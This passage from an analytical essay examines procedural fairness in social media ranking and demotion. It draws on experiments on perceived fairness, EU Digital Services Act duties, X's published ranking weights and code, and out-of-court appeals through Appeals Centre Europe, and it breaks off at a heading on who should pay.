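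This seems to contradict the Twitter study, where perceived fairness was more closely linked to procedure than to agreement. The results differ partly because the researchers asked different things. Twitter's users rated seven details of a process they had been through, while the bystanders read a short description of who had decided. That description didn't mention notice, reasons or appeal, so the experiment provides little evidence about those safeguards. The Twitter result is also easier to doubt, because respondents answered all the questions in one sitting and someone annoyed by the experience may have rated Twitter low on everything.

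There may be a psychological reason as well. Katsaros and colleagues explain that fair treatment matters to people partly because they take it as a sign that they belong to a group and have standing in it. When people deal with outsiders, they care more about the result. How far the theory applies online depends on whether users feel that they belong to Twitter or Facebook in this sense, which is an open question.

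Two other experiments fit the view that procedure is only part of what people judge. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of five ways to explain an algorithm's decision. Explanations generally improved understanding, but perceived fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* reports an experiment on 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter, in which the perceived fairness of a sanction depended on the kind of violation and on whether a company or other users did the moderating.

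Participants' reasons in the legitimacy experiment don't match the lawyers' list well. An impartial decision-maker is central to due process, and a quarter of participants suspected that contractors would carry out the platform's agenda. But only 8% of those who called expert panels the most impartial process mentioned independence from the platform. Their most common reason, cited by 24%, was the experts' training and knowledge, although the descriptions included very little about who the experts were.

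### When the procedure only looks fair

Readers can flag (report) a post they object to, and platforms may respond by removing or demoting it. Flagging is therefore one of the few ways readers can speak up about what a feed shows others. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) tested how the design of the flagging form affects the people who use it. They asked 2,936 Americans to pick one of seven offensive posts and flag it through one of 54 forms, assigned at random. The forms varied in their menu of violations (three versions), how much detail they gave about the guidelines (three levels), whether they included a text box, and whether the closing message mentioned a human reviewer, an automated one or neither.

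| Change to the form | Question | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a text box | Could you fully express your objections? | 4.94 to 5.67 |
| Adding guidelines with examples | Could you see enough of how the review works? | 5.15 to 5.44 |
| Naming a human or automated reviewer | Could you see enough of how the review works? | 5.32 to 5.30 (not significant) |

The text box had the largest effect, about half a standard deviation. This is almost true by definition, since a text box lets people express more. The box also made flagging feel slightly more demanding, and none of the design changes significantly affected how likely people said they were to flag posts in future. The second row is more interesting because people who saw the guidelines felt better informed about the review, even though the guidelines listed only what the platform prohibited, not how anyone would review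 the flag.

The exercise took place entirely within a survey, and no moderator reviewed what people wrote. The forms still raised people's sense of voice and transparency, which comes close to demonstrating MacCoun's warning that an authority can win goodwill with a hearing it ignores. The Facebook message has a somewhat similar problem, since it changed what people heard about a decision Facebook had already made.

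*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reports interviews with people who work in content moderation. One of them said that work on how well moderation works is often unrelated to work on how people perceive it. The same person said that a legitimate process needn't be popular, and "just has to be something that people can't really push back on."

One reply to the worry that a pleasant procedure could deceive people is that its effect is too weak to do much harm. People in the legitimacy experiment still gave lower ratings to decisions they disagreed with, whoever had made them. This reply has some merit, but it weakens the argument that platforms should adopt fair procedures to win acceptance, because an effect too weak to deceive people is also too weak to reconcile many of them to decisions they dislike.

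A second reply is that users will eventually find out that a procedure is a sham. When Shim and Jhaver asked participants how to improve flagging, they most often suggested a timely review and a notice of the outcome. In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), interviewees were frustrated that they could see little of the evidence behind decisions on their reports and had little chance to shape the process. Users like these would not stay content with a text box and no reply. But users can detect a sham only if they learn the outcome and can compare it with others, and a platform can withhold that information. The flagging experiment also measured people's feelings right after they submitted the form, so it can't show how long the goodwill lasts.

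It is better to measure actual fairness separately from perceived fairness. Suppose two platforms each demote 1,000 posts, 50 of them by mistake, and both offer a courteous appeal form. One platform's reviewers read the forms and restore 40 of the 50 posts, while the other platform restores none. A survey of authors who had just submitted the form might find no difference between the platforms, but counting the restored posts would reveal one. A platform could also check whether voice has any influence by having a second group of reviewers decide the same appeals without the authors' text. If both groups always reach the same decisions, the text has no effect on the outcome.

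People can also judge procedures too harshly, so a platform could run an honest one and get no credit for it. A quarter of participants in the legitimacy experiment thought that contractors would apply their own beliefs, though most platforms give contractors detailed rules and little room for interpretation. Surveys are still useful for finding out whether people understand a procedure and feel able to use it.

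### What this tells us about ranking

Most studies of ranking haven't examined whether fair procedures change how people judge or use platforms. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people chose posts to engage with from snapshots of Reddit's page of popular posts. Position influenced which posts got attention, but within the top ten it didn't significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or good people thought the posts were. This suggests that a lower position can lose an author readers without changing what people think of the post. The experiment didn't measure whether participants considered the order fair.

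*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to giving readers control. The researchers reordered people's own Twitter feeds by values that mattered to them, then asked 141 participants to pick out the reordered feed from a pair. This is a sensible first test, because a control gives readers little say if they can't see its effect. However, being able to recognise the reordered feed doesn't show that participants considered the procedure fair.

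*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* describes workshops that asked nine employees of Kiva, the lending site, about fairness in ranking. Their views may not match those of lenders or borrowers. One employee suggested copying a farmers' market that moves vendors between stalls so that everyone gets the best places at some time of year. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans deserved help, and proposed letting each lender choose at the outset whether to have Kiva select loans or to search for them. Yet when the researchers asked for indicators of fairness, the most popular choices were outcomes: how many lenders came back to lend again, and how often loans that were nearly funded or about to expire were fully funded. The employees struggled to say how Kiva could measure whether people saw it as fair.

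Explanations may even have the opposite effect for demotion from the one found for removal. A person whose post has disappeared already knows something happened to it, so an explanation can only add to what they know. Many people whose posts are demoted suspect nothing until a notice tells them. Pan and colleagues caution that transparency doesn't always create trust, and that people who learn more about what algorithms can do may become more sceptical. Sending honest notices could therefore make a platform fairer but lead its users to think it less fair.

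A platform could test the effects of fair procedures by taking authors whose posts it demotes anyway and randomly sending them nothing, a bare notice, a notice with reasons, or a notice with reasons and access to a working review. Every post would start out demoted, so the trial would not expose readers to extra harmful material. The researchers would need to record how many mistaken demotions each group got reversed, as well as trust and later violations, because the authors who heard nothing might well report the most trust.

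## What should a platform publish about its ranking?

A notice that gives reasons has to cite a rule. If a platform tells an author that it demoted a post as "engagement bait", the author needs to be able to look up what the platform means by that term. Readers depend on published rules even more, because platforms don't notify them about posts left out of their feeds.

### Fuller's tests

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, such as keeping the rules secret or changing them every day. Fuller drew eight tests from these failures. Rules should be general, public, clear, stable, free of contradictions and possible to obey. They should be prospective, applying only to what people do after the rules appear. Officials should also follow the rules, which Fuller thought was the most complex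 requirement.

Fuller had laws in mind, which govern people's conduct. A rule that demotes clickbait does too, so his tests fit demotion policies well. They fit ranking weights more loosely, because a weight of 5 on replies is an instruction to software, though people who post will plan around the weights if they know them. No one can expect a post's score to stay the same while the platform keeps retraining its model, but the platform can keep its aims and penalties fairly stable and announce changes to them in advance.

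### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to describe in their terms and conditions any restrictions they impose on what users post. The description must be public, clear and unambiguous, and must cover their moderation policies, procedures and tools, including the use of algorithms and human reviewers. Platforms must also tell users about significant changes and apply the restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. The Act counts demotion as moderation, so the terms should also describe any demotion policy.

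Article 27 covers recommender systems. *Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Act's definition, which includes systems "determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed" and so covers search results as well as feeds. Article 27(1) requires a platform to set out the "main parameters" of these systems in its terms, in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. Under Article 27(2), the parameters must explain why the system suggests certain items and include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

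These duties cover most of Fuller's tests but are weak on timing. Article 14 requires platforms to tell users about a significant change, but does not explicitly require them to do so before the change takes effect.

Articles 14 and 27 partly fill a gap that Article 17 leaves. A platform that halves the score of every political post may not owe a statement of reasons to the nurse whose post it misclassified, but it would find it hard to justify leaving the rule out of its terms. If the rule isn't a restriction under Article 14, it is probably a ranking criterion under Article 27, and to omit it the platform would have to argue that it isn't an important one.

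The wording still lets platforms disclose little. A platform could write, "We show you posts based mainly on your activity, because this makes your feed more relevant." That sentence gives a criterion and a reason, but most people could have guessed both.

Ranking Digital Rights' *F12. Algorithmic content curation, recommendation, and/or ranking systems* is a checklist for assessing companies. It has five questions about whether a company clearly discloses:

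- that it uses algorithms to rank content
- how they work, including the variables that influence them
- what control users have over those variables
- whether algorithmic ranking is on by default
- whether users can opt in to it

"Clearly" means that users can easily find and understand the information. Unlike Article 27(2), the checklist covers variables but not their relative importance. A company could answer every question satisfactorily without giving evidence that its answers were true.

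### Factors, demotion policies and source code

Platforms publish information about ranking in at least three forms, which let outsiders check different things.

| Form | Example | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language list of factors | TikTok's account of its For You feed | Which data the platform says it uses, and whether the controls it mentions exist | How much each factor counts |
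| Demotion policy | Meta's Content Distribution Guidelines | Whether a post fits a category that the platform says it demotes | Whether the platform demoted that post, and by how much |
| Source code | X's code for its For You feed | How the weights compare, and whether the code contains unannounced bonuses | Whether the live service runs the same code, and how many views a change costs |

TikTok's list dates from a 2020 post, *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou*. The list covers what the user does, information about the video such as captions and sounds, and device and account settings such as language. The post explains that finishing a long video counts for more than being in the same country as its creator. The list is easy to understand and gives a rough order of importance, but a creator whose views collapse can't use it to work out why.

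In 2021, Meta published guidelines that list types of content Facebook demotes, such as clickbait and posts asking for likes. The guidelines group these types by the aim of demoting them, such as encouraging accurate work. Authors can read them before posting, which is the purpose of Fuller's publicity test. The guidelines don't give the size of the demotions. They can also change. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop demoting fact-checked posts in the United States.

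Source code is the most detailed of the three, and X has the longest record of releasing it. The company, then called Twitter, published part of its ranking code in March 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called it highly redacted and incomplete but saw no sign that it was fake. Fortune (2023) quoted a critic who dismissed it as a political declaration. According to Social Media Today, the company then failed to keep the code up to date, although its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to do so.

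Even so, outsiders learned something from Twitter's code. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Twitter's page for subscribers advertised priority for their replies but didn't mention this apparently larger boost. The institute also warned against concluding that subscribers got two to four times as many views, since only Twitter could have measured the effect on reach.

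### X's code in 2026

In January 2026, Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, PPC Land reported. VentureBeat noticed that the January code left out the weights. The notes in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describe a May release that added a version of the ranking process that outsiders could run. On 13 August, X published the weights, along with the code that trains and runs its ranking model and the code that filters posts. Antipov's Russian report on that release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), lists many of the numbers. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* is a later reading by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

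| Predicted reaction | Weight in August 2026 | Weight after 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 20 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

These numbers work as in the earlier invented example. If a reader has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the August weights give 0.05 for the like and −0.023 for the report.

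Many people misread the weights. Since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. But the weights apply to the predicted chances of likes and reports, not to their counts, and people report posts so rarely that the weight for reports has to be large to matter. X added an explanation to the code the next day. Publishing a rule evidently doesn't always make it clear. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, has suggested that users paste the code and their account data into a chatbot to find out what affects their posts.

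Stability is hard to judge, and an author who follows only one number could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Mick recorded at least four changes to X's weight on "not interested" between August and the latest release, and his summary is that it now "costs more". That's true compared with copying a link, since the ratio between the two weights rose from about 2.2 to 2.8. Compared with a like, the ratio fell from about 86 to 79, because X also raised the weight on likes.

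The code also contains rules that a list of weights would miss. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August release, explains that X applies 26 extra visibility checks when the reader doesn't follow the author. Some of these checks use spam filters that X tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which also causes more false alarms. Antipov observes that this would explain authors' common complaint that their regular followers keep reacting to posts while new readers disappear. Another filter removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazil's 2026 elections, and a comment beside it quotes the Brazilian law. Publishing a rule together with its legal basis is close to what Fuller would have wanted.

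X's public code doesn't always show whether X is applying the rules in it. On 19 November, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, but left them switched off, which gave anyone who read the code some warning. X has since started checking the labels when it builds a feed. According to X's description, a post labelled for fishing for replies gets no credit for predicted replies. But the final switch for this penalty isn't in the public code, so Mick could only guess that it was on.

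Practice can also depart from the rules by accident. In July 2026, X fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts people didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). The same month, Musk promised that independent reviewers would confirm that the live system matched the published code. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reported that, as of 25 July, neither Musk nor X had named a reviewer or explained the procedure. Until someone does this check, the code is strong evidence of how X's engineers designed the ranking but weaker evidence of how any particular feed was produced.

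### What counts as a main parameter when a model learns the ranking?

Article 27 suits a system whose engineers choose the inputs, such as an author's follower count or a video's length, and decide how much each one matters. X said in January that it had removed such hand-engineered features. Its model instead takes a reader's recent actions as input and learns which patterns in them predict the next reaction. *x-algo*, a project based on the May code, describes a ranker that uses scrambled ID numbers for posts and authors but not the content of the post. The model may therefore rank posts about gardening highly for gardeners even though nobody at X set a parameter for that topic.

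X still uses hand-set weights at the next step, where a formula combines the roughly sixty predictions the model makes for each post. An outsider can therefore see that in August a predicted reply counted ten times as much as a predicted like, but not why the model expected a particular reader to reply. X has published the model's design and training code but not the live version's trained values, so nobody outside the company can reproduce a real score.

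A new model can therefore change the feed while every published weight stays the same. In October 2026, Musk announced changes to X's recommendations, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that the changes were meant to better predict how long people look at a post and whether they finish reading it. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to a post's score. If a retrained model predicted 25 more seconds of viewing for each essay, each essay's score would rise by 0.10, as much as if its predicted chance of a like rose by 20 percentage points.

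Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, doubts that ranking systems can be completely explained, because they are too complex for people to follow and keep changing as users react to them. Platforms can only pick out the most important factors, and people disagree about which those are. Leerssen discusses an alternative that Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann call observability, in which outsiders get continuing access to data on what the platform does instead of relying on descriptions of the algorithm.

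That is a good reason to ask for data as well, but a platform can still find out which inputs matter in its own system. It could rerank a million feeds, once without the reader's viewing history and once without the reader's location. If 60% of the top ten posts changed in the first test and 3% in the second, it could truthfully say that viewing history matters far more than location. It would have to test related inputs together, because removing location alone might change little if the reader's language still indicates where they are.

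For a learned system, a sensible account of the main parameters would cover what data the model uses, which reactions it predicts, how the platform combines those predictions, and what the platform adjusts afterwards. Tests like these would supply the "relative importance" that Article 27(2) mentions.

### What people see in the apps

Few people read terms and conditions, let alone code. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) recorded 210 cues that users see in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn, such as "why am I seeing this" panels, ad labels and "see less" buttons. For each cue, they noted whether it appeared next to the item it concerned, whether it led to evidence such as a history or public archive, and whether it offered a way to contest the decision.

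| Subject of the cue | Number | Next to the item | Leads to evidence | Can be contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and recommendation | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and integrity | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Cues about ranking were the most common but the least likely to appear beside the item or lead to evidence. Ranking cues did slightly better than advertising cues on contestability, although Guo and Wei write that they did worse than both other groups. Most cues took effort to find. Those in menus or information panels typically took two taps to reach, and those in policy pages took five. Guo and Wei call this "compliance by displacement", because a platform can say it provides an explanation while putting it where few people will look.

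A bad guess about a reader's tastes usually calls for a control rather than an appeal, so the low figure for contesting a ranking is less damning than it sounds. But 86% of the cues that let people do something didn't explain what would happen. Someone who taps "see less" can't tell whether this hides one post or a whole subject, or for how long.

These percentages describe what two researchers found on particular phones and accounts, and the moderation figures are based on only 29 cues. The study didn't test whether the explanations were accurate, so a platform could do well on all three measures even if its prominent, well-documented explanation of its ranking was wrong.

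### Which aims should a platform declare?

Readers can't tell from the weights alone what a platform is trying to achieve. A platform might weight replies heavily to encourage conversation, to keep people in the app or to make room for more advertisements. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) distinguish sixteen objectives that can guide recommendations. One of them, independent advice, is the benchmark, and the other fifteen are reasons a platform might depart from it. The sample declarations below are invented.

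| Group | Objectives | A possible declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice | "We order results only by how well they fit your request" |
| Immediate gain | Earning from other firms' sales, selling its own products, getting more money from users, paid placement, making room for ads, learning users' preferences | "Paying subscribers' posts rank higher" |
| Future gain | Keeping users engaged, shaping perceptions, steering demand to suit operations, making users depend on its other services, protecting its position as a gateway | "We favour posts that bring people back the next day" |
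| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties, ideological or social influence, public welfare, safety and integrity | "We lower posts that fact-checkers rate false" |

Franck and Peitz write mainly about the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, or gatekeepers. They note that users and businesses often can't tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid or because it belongs to the platform. This suggests that a platform should disclose an aim if knowing it would change how people view the order. Payment, favouring the platform's own products and political aims clearly meet that test. Engagement does too, since a reader may take "recommended for you" as advice when the system chose the post to keep them scrolling. A platform probably doesn't need to announce each small experiment, such as one to learn whether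 someone likes jazz.

Declaring an aim doesn't make it acceptable. The Digital Markets Act, for example, restricts gatekeepers from favouring their own products in rankings, whatever they disclose. A declaration can also be too vague to be very useful. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, Coleman has said that X wants a system that people like, trust and find fair, but almost any set of weights could be consistent with that aim.

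A better declaration would name the measurements a platform uses to decide whether to adopt a change to its ranking. For example, a platform might state that it adopts changes only if they increase the share of users who return the next day and don't increase reports. An auditor could compare this statement with the company's records of which changes it adopted. The statement would fit naturally under Article 27(2), because a platform can't honestly explain why one criterion outweighs another without saying what it wants the ranking to achieve.

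### Do published rules help manipulators?

Platforms usually defend secrecy by arguing that spammers exploit published rules, and X's releases give that argument some support. *x-algo*, a toolkit built using the May code, scores and improves posts. About two weeks after the August release, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, advised musicians and marketers on how native video, "reply loops" and link penalties affect promotion. Three months later, X introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, shares and clicks. Such posts existed long before the release, so publication didn't create the problem, but a published weight of 20 for copying a link gives authors an obvious reason to ask readers to do it.

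Publishing ranking weights helps manipulators less than it might seem to. An author who knows the weight on replies still has to write something that people are likely to answer, which could be a good question or an insult. If insults rank above good questions, the platform has chosen a poor weight or left out a necessary penalty, and secrecy wouldn't fix either mistake. Secrecy also favours professionals, who can post hundreds of variations to see what works, over people who post twice a week.

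The objection is much stronger for detection signals. If a platform announces that it labels an account as spam after twelve identical replies in an hour, spammers will stop at eleven. But it can say that it demotes accounts for pasting the same reply under many posts, why it does so, and for how long, without giving the number. Tax authorities similarly publish what people owe and the penalties for evasion, but not what triggers an inspection. X roughly follows this approach. It published its weights and the names of its labels, some of which last 30 days, but withheld several thresholds and the prompts for the AI model that checks posts.

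Some facts about ranking are partly rules and partly detection signals. Antipov reports that a complaint affects ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. Authors who know this can be reassured that a hostile group can't bury a post by sharing its link in a chat and reporting it together. But the group also learns that its members need to get the post into their home feeds first. That is harder to arrange, so publishing the rule probably helps authors more than attackers.

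Keeping signals private disadvantages people whom the platform labels by mistake. They can usually contest a label if they know the rule and which posts it concerns, even if they don't know the threshold. But they can't find out whether the hidden part of the system really looks for spam, since a platform could describe almost any penalty as a detection signal. Someone independent has to be able to inspect that part. Söderlund and colleagues similarly argue that the effect of the DSA's transparency rules as a whole depends heavily on the bodies that oversee them.

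## How can a person appeal a ranking decision?

A platform whose rules pass inspection can still apply them wrongly to one post, and the author then needs a way to get the decision changed. The DSA gives people in the EU three steps: the platform explains its decision, the author can complain to the platform, and an outside body can review the dispute.

Suppose a cancer charity posts a picture from a breast cancer leaflet, and the platform's software mistakes it for near-nudity and halves the post's ranking score in every feed. The charity can appeal only if it finds out that the score was reduced. If it does, the appeal should be easy, because the platform applied a written rule and the charity can show that the rule doesn't apply to the picture.

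### What the platform must tell the author

Under Article 17, the platform must send the charity a statement of reasons by the day the demotion starts, if it has the charity's electronic contact details. The example in the right-hand column of this table is invented.

| What Article 17 requires | What the charity might read |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long | "We have lowered this post in feeds across the EU for 30 days." |
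| The facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report | "The picture shows a bare breast. Nobody reported it." |
| Whether the platform used automated tools to find the post or make the decision | "Software found the post and made the decision." |
| The law or rule it relied on, and why the post falls under it | "Our rule on near-nudity covers bare breasts outside a medical setting. We saw no sign of one." |
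| The ways to challenge the decision | "You can complain to us, use a certified dispute settlement body or go to court." |

The fourth row matters most for an appeal, because the charity can see from it what to disprove. Article 17 requires the statement to be precise enough for the person to use the remedies it lists. GFF, a German civil liberties group, complained that Instagram often falls short of this. According to GFF, users can't tell why Instagram suspended an account or acted against a post, and when they ask, the answer often comes late or adds nothing.

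Article 17 doesn't require the platform to say how far it lowered the post. The charity therefore wouldn't know whether the post had lost a tenth of its score or nine-tenths, and the size of the loss would affect whether a complaint was worth the trouble.

If the platform sends no statement at all, it breaks the law. The time limit for complaining under Article 20 doesn't start until the platform informs the user, but this does little to help the charity, which will probably never know it was demoted.

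The charity also has no right under these articles to be told that the platform did *not* demote its post. The platform does not have to send a statement if the post ranked low only because few people were interested, so a charity that receives no statement cannot tell whether there was no demotion or the platform concealed one. A page in each account that showed every demotion in force, or showed that there were none, would remove most of this doubt. It could leave out the deceptive commercial content that Article 17 already exempts.

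### Complaining to the platform

Article 20 requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Platforms must handle complaints promptly and carefully, and reverse the decision if a complaint shows it was wrong. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and platforms may not decide complaints solely by automated means. The article sets no minimum for how much a person has to do. A reviewer who looked at the leaflet for a minute would clearly meet the requirement, but it is less clear whether one who approved a software recommendation every three seconds would.

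People who reported a post can use the same system if the platform takes no action. A reader can therefore complain that a platform failed to remove or demote something, but not that its recommendations don't match the reader's tastes.

Until now, the charity would have had trouble making its case to Facebook or Instagram. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that the platforms' appeals processes didn't let users explain themselves or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The platform would have reviewed the picture again without learning about the leaflet.

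On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). According to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta will add a text box to its complaint form and let users attach up to three files. People will also be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta will stop urging them to consult a lawyer before they report.

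The charity could now attach the leaflet, but it is unclear whether anyone would read it. In the flagging experiment, a text box made people feel heard even though no moderator saw what they wrote. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that a text box and an attachment will be enough to reverse unjustified account suspensions, because Meta apparently handles complaints automatically too. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, which documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who checks the evidence and what part automation plays, and wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

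The Commission told Ströbele Romero that ending this part of the case was not a finding that Meta now complies. It is still investigating how Meta treats the visibility of political content, which bears more directly on ranking.

### Taking the dispute outside

If the platform rejects the complaint, the charity can choose any dispute settlement body certified under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of both platforms and users, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, and the user can still go to court at any time, according to the Czech regulator CTU's guide, *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. The European Commission notes that the bodies can't impose a settlement, although both sides must engage with them in good faith.

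The best-documented body is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several other services. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*, it started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, the review panel that Meta created and funded. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, describes the appeal process. A user fills in a short form, and the centre checks that it can take the case and asks the platform for the content. If the platform sends it, reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform hasn't sent it within 30 days, the centre may make a "default decision" for the user without judging the merits.

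The reviewers of the charity's appeal would check only whether the leaflet broke the near-nudity rule. They would not consider whether the rule was a good one, and their decision would not apply to other posts that the same classifier had demoted by mistake.

The centre began to accept disputes about demotion only in March 2026, the last month that report covers. A removal case gives some idea of how the charity might fare. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of a nude picture with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the dispute began. The centre took an average of 65 days across all its cases, and has since cut that by about two weeks.

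### Where disputes get stuck

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on 13 November 2026, concluded that the system works and is developing, but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. Outside researchers carried out the study and consulted dispute bodies, platforms and national regulators. It covers which decisions qualify for review, how platforms and dispute bodies exchange information, how platforms tell users about the bodies, who pays, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions. It doesn't judge whether any platform broke the law. The Commission held a workshop on Article 21 with the largest platforms in October and plans to use the study in supervising them.

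Disagreements over eligibility already affect removals. YouTube, for example, maintains that comments fall outside the DSA. Demotion raises a harder problem, because a platform could answer that the charity's post ranked low for lack of interest, not because of any rule. The dispute body would have to settle this before considering the leaflet.

Exchanging information is difficult for a different reason. An outside reviewer usually can't see a removed post unless the platform hands it over. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 items from October 2025 to September 2026 and received two, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). YouTube, which Google owns, had said a year earlier that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data (Black Belt News Network, 2025). Privacy is a legitimate concern, particularly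 when a dispute involves someone's messages or a private account. But the centre reported in May 2026 that it had since reached a data-sharing agreement with YouTube, so a lack of safeguards can't easily explain why it received so little content afterwards.

A demoted post is still online, so the charity can send a link to it. The centre already uses such links for reported posts that a platform left up, when the platform doesn't respond. But only the platform's records can show whether it lowered the post's score and under which rule, so a dispute body would need a log entry giving the penalty, its dates and the grounds for it. The entry would usually contain much less personal information than the content of a suspended account.

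Many people never learn that they can use a dispute body. In July 2025, the centre and other bodies wrote to TikTok asking it to inform users better. TikTok replied that it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but it did not answer the centre's reminder in December. Article 17 requires this information in the statement of reasons, so an author who receives no statement is not told about the decision or how to appeal it.

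Finally, the platform may ignore the result. RTÉ (2025) reported that up to August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the centre's decisions that it responded to. In the year to March 2026, the centre decided more than 1,000 disputes brought by three groups that monitor hate speech, but knew of only a handful of decisions that had been carried out. The platforms had rejected the rest or not replied.

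If the charity wins its appeal, it might not be able to tell whether the platform has carried out the decision. Anyone can check that a removed post is back, but the charity can't see whether the score has returned from 0.15 to 0.30, and low viewing figures two months later wouldn't prove that the penalty was still in place. Platforms should therefore have to confirm in writing that they have lifted a penalty, and auditors could check a sample of these confirmations against the platforms' records.

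### What the 74% means

The centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Where it could review the content, it overturned 74% of the platforms' decisions, up from 59% in the year to March. This rate covers only disputed decisions, so it can't be used to estimate how often platforms are wrong overall.

The share of decisions that a dispute body overturns doesn't show how often a platform is wrong, mainly because people choose what to dispute. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, and 20,000 of those removals (2%) are mistakes. If 200 of the users it wronged go to a dispute body, along with 70 whose posts did break the rules, a body that judged every case correctly would overturn 200 of 270 decisions, or 74%, even though 98% of the platform's removals were right. A platform that was wrong far more often could have the same overturn rate if most of the people it wronged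 didn't complain.

Disputes then drop out for other reasons. In the year to March, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made about 10,300 decisions. It could review the content in only 2,907 of these. The other 7,378, or 72%, were default decisions, mostly about suspended accounts. The centre rightly leaves default decisions out of the 59% and the 74%, because a platform's failure to send a post doesn't show that it judged the post wrongly. Counting them would have raised the centre's figure for the year to March to 88%. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) did count them in its share of more than three-quarters, so that share can't be compared directly with the 59% and the 74%.

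The result also depends on the kinds of dispute that reach the centre.

| Decision under dispute, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left up a reported post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform demoted a post | No separate figure | No separate figure |

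Nearly three-quarters of the reviewed disputes were about posts the platform had left up. The three monitoring groups brought more than a third of all reviewed disputes, and they presumably chose posts they thought clearly broke the rules. Organised complaints like these help find gaps in enforcement, but they are far from a random sample.

A change in the mix of disputes may explain part of the rise from 59% to 74%. Fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes between April and September 2026. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre found violations in 86% of the scam cases in which the platform had left the content up. A larger share of such cases would raise the overall rate even if platforms handled every type of dispute as well as before.

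The most relevant figure for the charity is probably the overturn rate for posts that platforms removed as nudity or sexual activity. The centre reviewed 229 of these decisions and overturned 48%. An author with good evidence therefore has a fair chance once someone looks at the picture, though the rate for demotions could be quite different because they concern borderline material.

Nobody can yet calculate that rate from the centre's published totals, because neither its report for the year to March nor its November announcement gives a separate figure for visibility disputes. Even a separate overturn rate wouldn't show how often platforms demote posts wrongly, since authors can dispute only the demotions they know about. To estimate that, an independent reviewer would have to judge a random sample of all demotions, including those the authors don't know about.

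### Who should pay?

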